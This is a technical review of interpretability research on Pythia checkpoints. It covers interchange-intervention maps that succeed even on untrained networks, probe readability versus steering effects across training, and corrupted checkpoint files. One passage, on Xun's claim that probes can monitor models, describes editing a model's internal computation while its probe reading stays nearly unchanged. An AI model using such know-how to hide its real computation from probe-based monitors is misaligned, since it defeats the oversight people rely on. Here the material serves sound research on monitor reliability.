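Tanyel and Ayvaz generalised this comparison by proving that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the first example, swapping along the diagonal raises the second number by 1, and swapping along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In language models, they found trained directions that worked even at places where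 copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

### Connecting two features that the network keeps apart

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that neither direction has to be ignored or dormant. They tested Pythia-1B for a deliberately absurd algorithm that gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one. The model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so it doesn't follow this algorithm.

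Suppose g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", n is −1 for any singular subject, and the model chooses a plural verb when n is above zero. A linear map can change the coordinates to u = g + n and v = g, with u assigned to the variable. The inverse map is g = v and n = u − v.

| Activation | g | n | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "woman" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "man", with u from "woman" | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

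After the swap, n is 1 and the model writes "are". The map used the difference in gender to change the verb's number. In this example, a rotation could raise n by at most 1, which is only enough to reach the boundary at zero. With a larger gap between the genders, a rotation would also change the verb.

In experiments on Pythia-1B, the researchers rotated the model's activations and then applied a linear function, which only had to be invertible, to two of the new coordinates. Swapping one of the resulting coordinates strongly changed the verb, while swaps after a rotation alone had weaker and less consistent effects. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They proved that such linear functions exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. The proof for rotations needs stricter conditions.

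The rule about gender is implausible, but the same method can also support a plausible rule. Llama 3.1 8B might store the fact that 7 + 4 produces a carry when it adds 27 and 64. If so, replacing that with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a linear map of the same kind could produce such changes. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore hardly needs those dimensions, although later layers may have compensated for their loss.

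Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved activations around the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural sentences already lay on opposite sides of the boundary between the two verb forms. For the parasite features, activations from all ordinary sentences lay in a region where the output stayed the same.

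This check could be too strict early in training, when a model may always give "is" a higher probability than "are", even though plural subjects already raise the probability of "are". It would then be better to measure how the odds of the two verbs change from one position to another in ordinary sentences.

### Testing the map on new names

Another reply is that a map should work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the main experiments on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but reused many of the names from training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even flexible maps failed on the random version of Pythia-410M. On the fully trained version, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear one worked reasonably well. The maps for random networks had probably learned to recognise particular names, much as a probe can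 memorise the tags of particular words.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also treat generalisation as central. Geiger helped develop the method that Sutter and colleagues criticise. The three compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so.

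They add that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multilayer reversible networks. That was true for the algorithm that stores the whole first vector, but Sutter and colleagues did learn the maps for the indirect-object algorithm. A random Pythia model can therefore pass the minimal test in practice as well as in theory, so the test cannot show when a model acquires the representation. A more informative onset would be the first checkpoint at which a map trained on some names works on others. Sutter and colleagues tested maps on new names only in random and fully trained models.

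However, testing on new inputs wouldn't expose every false connection. A map that links gender to verb number might work as well on "king" and "queen" as on "man" and "woman", because the gender and number directions it uses both generalize to other words. Researchers would still need to compare the effect of the swap with the effect of copying the whole activation between sentences that differ only in gender.

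### Complexity and untrained baselines

Researchers can also report accuracy for maps of several sizes, as they have done for probes. In Pythia-410M, the map needed for near-perfect accuracy became simpler during training, until a linear one was almost enough. This shows that training made the order of the names easier to control, which the curve for the 8-layer map alone would not show. But the results don't establish which size of map should define the onset.

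Whatever the size, the researcher should train the same kind of map on the network at step 0, with the same data and number of training steps. For the 8-layer map, this baseline is already close to 100%, so the map's success later in training is no evidence that the model has learned anything. Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve this, because the difference would be negative for the two smallest Pythia models, and a map that scores 100% at step 0 can't improve even if the model goes on to learn the task. To detect learning, the researcher needs a simpler map or a harder test, such as one with new names, on which the untrained network fails.

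## Pythia from 160 million to 12 billion parameters: reading, answering and steering compared

Sutter and colleagues used maps so flexible that their interventions succeeded even on untrained Pythia models. Xun used a much more restricted intervention, adding a probe's own direction at a single site in the network. Xun tested this across six model sizes and eight checkpoints and concluded that representations become readable before they become causal.

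### Three measures

The models have 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the checkpoints run from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the end of training. Xun used four families of tasks. One tests a contrast between answer formats, and the other three add misleading surface cues, a learned expectation that conflicts with the answer, or interference from a related pattern. There are 192 cases.

Xun gives each prompt x an answer score

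s(x) = z_answer(x) − max z_other(x)

where z is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The answer score is positive if the designated answer beats every other word.

For the first measure, Xun trained a linear probe to predict the target variable and calculated its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second measure is the AUROC of the model's own answer score.

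The third measure is the effect of steering. Xun added λŵ to the activation, where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and calculated e(λ), the average change in the answer score. Random directions of the same length at the same site served as the control:

z = (e − average effect of random directions) / (standard deviation of those effects)

Xun treats a z between −2 and 2 as no different from random.

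### Early reading, late answers and little steering

The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from the first checkpoint on, and at least 0.982 on separate test data. (Xun also reports three cases in which the two scores differ by more than 0.1. That is impossible if these minima apply to single cases, so they are probably averages.)

The models' own answer scores improved much more slowly. The table gives their AUROC for the four sizes with complete results.

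| Training step | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.481 | 0.512 |
| 4,000 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.632 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

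The table doesn't support Xun's claim that this information appears later in larger models. With a threshold of 0.7, the onset is at step 16,000 for the 6.9B model, 32,000 for the 2.8B and 12B models, and 143,000 for the 1B model, the smallest of the four.

Steering rarely had a clear effect. These are the z values, each covering all four task families:

| Training step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
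|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | −2.68 | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | −2.65 | −0.57 | −2.48 | −0.55 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
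| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 cells, steering along the probe's direction changed the answer score no more than steering along random directions did. It made the score worse in four early cells and better in one, the 12B model at step 8,000, but that improvement was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 cells should fall outside the range of the random directions by chance, so chance could explain the single improvement.

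The early failures are harder to dismiss. All twelve values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative and average −1.4, while the later values average 0.3. The twelve aren't fully independent, since the models share their training data, but the pattern suggests that pushing activations towards the answer really did push the output away from it. She et al. saw something similar in CrystalCoder, where steering lowered accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. They attributed the early drop to noisy directions but didn't compare them with random ones.

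### What the preregistration covers

Xun fixed the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the results. Xun first tested whether onsets shift with model size. The slope was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87, so the result was inconclusive. Xun also tested whether the models' milestones follow a consistent trend over training. Three sizes showed a trend in the same direction and three showed none, which fell short of the required majority. One of the three trends, in the 2.8B model, counted only because its interval ended about six trillionths below zero. About a third of the cases developed backwards by Xun's definition.

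Xun then explained these failures by saying that reading, answering and steering develop at different speeds. That may be right, but it is an interpretation of the results, not a prediction they confirmed. When analyzing the order of events, Xun also reports that the probe came first in 11 of 11 cases. But the milestones in those cases already followed the expected order, so the result is partly circular, and it leaves out the other 181 cases.

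### Is the probe reading the prompt?

Xun reports no untrained baseline and no control task. The first checkpoint Xun tests is step 1,000, when a Pythia model has already processed about 2.1 billion tokens. According to Pythia Paths, an online guide to the models, the public checkpoints include step 0 and ten more between steps 1 and 512, so Xun could have tested the probes much earlier in training.

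Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, studied questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Pythia-1.4B, a linear probe for the day of the year had an R² of 0.956 at step 0, before any training, because the dates are in the prompt and random weights pass that information on.

Xun's target variables may be just as easy to read from the prompt. If one template always goes with one label, for instance, a probe can predict the label from a word in that template. Xun gives no example prompts, so readers can't check this. The probe scores therefore don't show that the models had learned anything about the variable by step 1,000.

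Xun nevertheless takes these results as strong support for using probes to monitor models. But a probe that reads information from the prompt would score just as well whether or not the model used that information. Fadnavis and colleagues altered the activations of a fully trained model, Gemma 2 2B, to shift the part used for calculating durations by 71 days while keeping the probe's reading within 6 days of the correct date.

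### A gap without a second date

Xun's results show a gap between reading and steering, as studies of finished models had, but they don't show that steering comes later, because that would require knowing when each began to work. The probes were already near their maximum at the first checkpoint, so their onset could be anywhere from step 0 to step 1,000. Steering never became reliable at any model size, so it has no onset.

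The evidence for a delay between the probe and the model's own answers is better, because the answers do improve. But a probe trained on labels should succeed first anyway. The answer score also subtracts the strongest rival among all words, so it can fall when the model assigns a higher probability to "the", even if the choice between the possible answers stays the same. Subtracting only the score of another candidate answer would give a cleaner measure.

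The steering test may also have been too insensitive. The noise floor, which Xun defines as the median size of the effects of random directions, rises from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The largest effect of any probe direction was 0.016. Xun says this is at or below the floor for the three largest models, but the floor for the 2.8B model is 0.012, so the claim holds only for the 6.9B and 12B models. By Xun's own rule, effects below the floor are unresolved, so they are not evidence that steering has no effect.

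The floor is also hard to reconcile with the one success. If random effects average about zero, an effect of at most 0.016 can give a z of 2.49 only if the standard deviation of the random effects is about 0.006 or less, far below the typical random effect of 0.033 in the 12B model. Either random effects were unusually small in that cell, or Xun calculated the two figures from different averages.

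### Does the model increasingly ignore the direction?

Xun proposes that the gap arises because the model writes the variable into its activations more and more strongly during training, while later layers use it less and less. In the 12B model, the typical size of an activation's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. At the end, the effect of a steering vector of length 1 was only 0.108% of that component's typical size.

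The ratio e(1)/C can't show this, because it falls whenever C grows. The final effect works out at 0.0023. Exactly the same effect at step 1,000 would have been 6% of C, so the ratio would have fallen from 6% to 0.1% without any change in how later layers respond. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, the component's own contribution to the answer is roughly

e(1) × C

which increases with C. In the finished 12B model, this is about 0.005, so the component does seem to contribute very little. But that is a fact about one checkpoint, and the measured effect is below the noise floor.

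### Why swapping works in the same models

In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues changed grammatical choices by swapping activations along a probe's direction. The average effect on the log odds was between 3.1 and 3.7, compared with at most 0.05 for random directions. Xun, by contrast, found almost no effect.

One difference is the size of the edit. A swap takes its value from a second sentence, so it adjusts to the range the model normally uses. Xun's vector has a fixed length of 1, which is 26 times the typical component in the 12B model at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end of training. Xun reports that stronger edits didn't help either, but doesn't list the strengths, so they may have been too weak. When She and colleagues added a happiness direction to the finished chat version of CrystalCoder, a strength of 40 in each of the last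 seven layers left the reply neutral. The same strength in each of the last eleven produced a reply about how happy the model was.

Size alone can't explain the difference, though. In the finished 12B model, the averages of two equally common classes are at most about 2C = 4.3 apart along the probe's direction. If the effect grows in proportion to the distance moved, a full swap would change the answer score by about 4.3 × 0.0023 = 0.01. Even if the true effect of Xun's vector were as large as the noise floor, the swap would change the score by only 0.14. Arora and colleagues' average for the 6.9B model, the largest they tested, was 3.4 in the same units.

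The site probably matters more. Arora and colleagues took the position with the largest effect in each layer, whereas Xun used one site per case, chosen by the probe's score. When almost every probe is nearly perfect, that score is a poor guide to where steering will work, and it may even favour the wrong layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering in multimodal language models tended to work best in layers before the probe score levelled off. This may be because the output word is already being determined by the layer where a feature is easiest to read.

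The tasks also differ. The Pythia models in this range choose the right continuation in 82 to 89% of Arora and colleagues' examples, so they must have some route from the grammatical feature to the next word. On Xun's tasks, their answers stay near chance for thousands of steps, and they may have no such route during that time. But by the end of training, the 12B model's answer score reaches 0.909 and steering still has no measurable effect, so its answers must depend mainly on something other than this direction at this site.

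### When a readable direction moves the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a way to analyse such failures. Suppose that a researcher adds a small vector v to an activation to make a set of words, such as those expressing refusal, more likely. Their total probability changes by about

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a change in the activation into changes in the word scores, and r is 1 for the chosen words and 0 for the others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor measures how strongly v affects the output overall. The second is small if the chosen words are very unlikely or almost certain. The third is positive if v raises the scores of the chosen words relative to the others, and negative if it lowers them.

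In four fully trained models, a low first factor reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and a low second factor reduced it by 95%. A negative third factor reversed the effect, which could explain why steering was harmful at Xun's early checkpoints. The second factor can't explain the missing effects, because Xun measured word scores rather than probabilities.

A probe's training doesn't reward any of these factors. In Gemma 2 2B, Fadnavis and colleagues found that removing the date probe's directions lowered accuracy on duration questions by 0.6 percentage points, while removing four directions found by training on the model's output lowered it from 42% to zero. The angle between the two sets was about 88 degrees, as expected for random directions. They also report that in Pythia-1.4B, removing the trained directions caused damage only after training had begun. This is partly automatic, since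 an untrained model has almost no accuracy to lose.

Arora and colleagues' results show that a probe's direction isn't always this far from what the model uses. Shafran and Geva improved probes by restricting them to directions that strongly affect the output. This raised the median steering effect by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check that needs less computation, which applies the model's own readout to each layer's activations to predict where steering will work. Neither method seems to have been used in a study across checkpoints.

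Xun's experiment most needs a positive control. A researcher could apply the same edit, with the same strengths and the same rule for choosing a site, to subject-verb agreement in the fully trained Pythia models. If the edit failed to make "are" more likely relative to "is", the method would be too weak to show anything about the other tasks.

### Replication

Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2, another family with public checkpoints. The probes again scored highly from the start and steering again had little effect, but the overall pattern was weaker. The preregistered rules capped the verdict at "weak" when fewer than three sizes were tested. Since the replication used the same kind of edit, it can't show whether a better edit would have worked.

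No independent replication or critique seems to have appeared. Before this study, Arora and colleagues had tracked swaps across checkpoints, and She and colleagues had measured how steering develops during training, although Xun says no one had. In both earlier studies, interventions began to work during training.

### Checkpoints that were copies

Before running the experiments, Xun compared hashes of all the weight files and found that files for different checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B contained the same weights. Xun discarded those files and used another version that passed the check.

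*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (William Li, 2026) traced the problem through five generations of public files. In the latest generation, the standard 2.8B model had two sets of files. One had the same weights at every checkpoint, and these were nearly identical to the final weights of a sister model trained on text with duplicates removed. The other contained the sister model's weights at each step. EleutherAI, which released Pythia, has been correcting the files.

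Using either set would invalidate an attempt to determine when the standard model acquires a representation. The first set would produce flat curves, and its "untrained" baseline would come from an almost fully trained network, so a researcher could conclude that random weights contain the feature and can even do the task. The second set would produce curves that look normal but come from a different model.

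Comparing hashes within one model's files catches the first error but not the second, because the copied checkpoints differ from each other. The researcher also has to compare hashes between models, and check that the loss starts at chance level at step 0 and then falls.

Even distinct, working checkpoints can have misleading labels. Li resumed training the sister model from step 0 on each version of the text. The standard version produced weights slightly closer to the published ones, which suggests that EleutherAI trained the model on the wrong text. Pythia Paths also warns that in an older release of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, "step 1,000" meant 500 weight updates, with batches twice as large. EleutherAI initialised the 6.9B and 12B models differently from the smaller ones, so differences between the two groups in Xun's tables may not be due to size alone.
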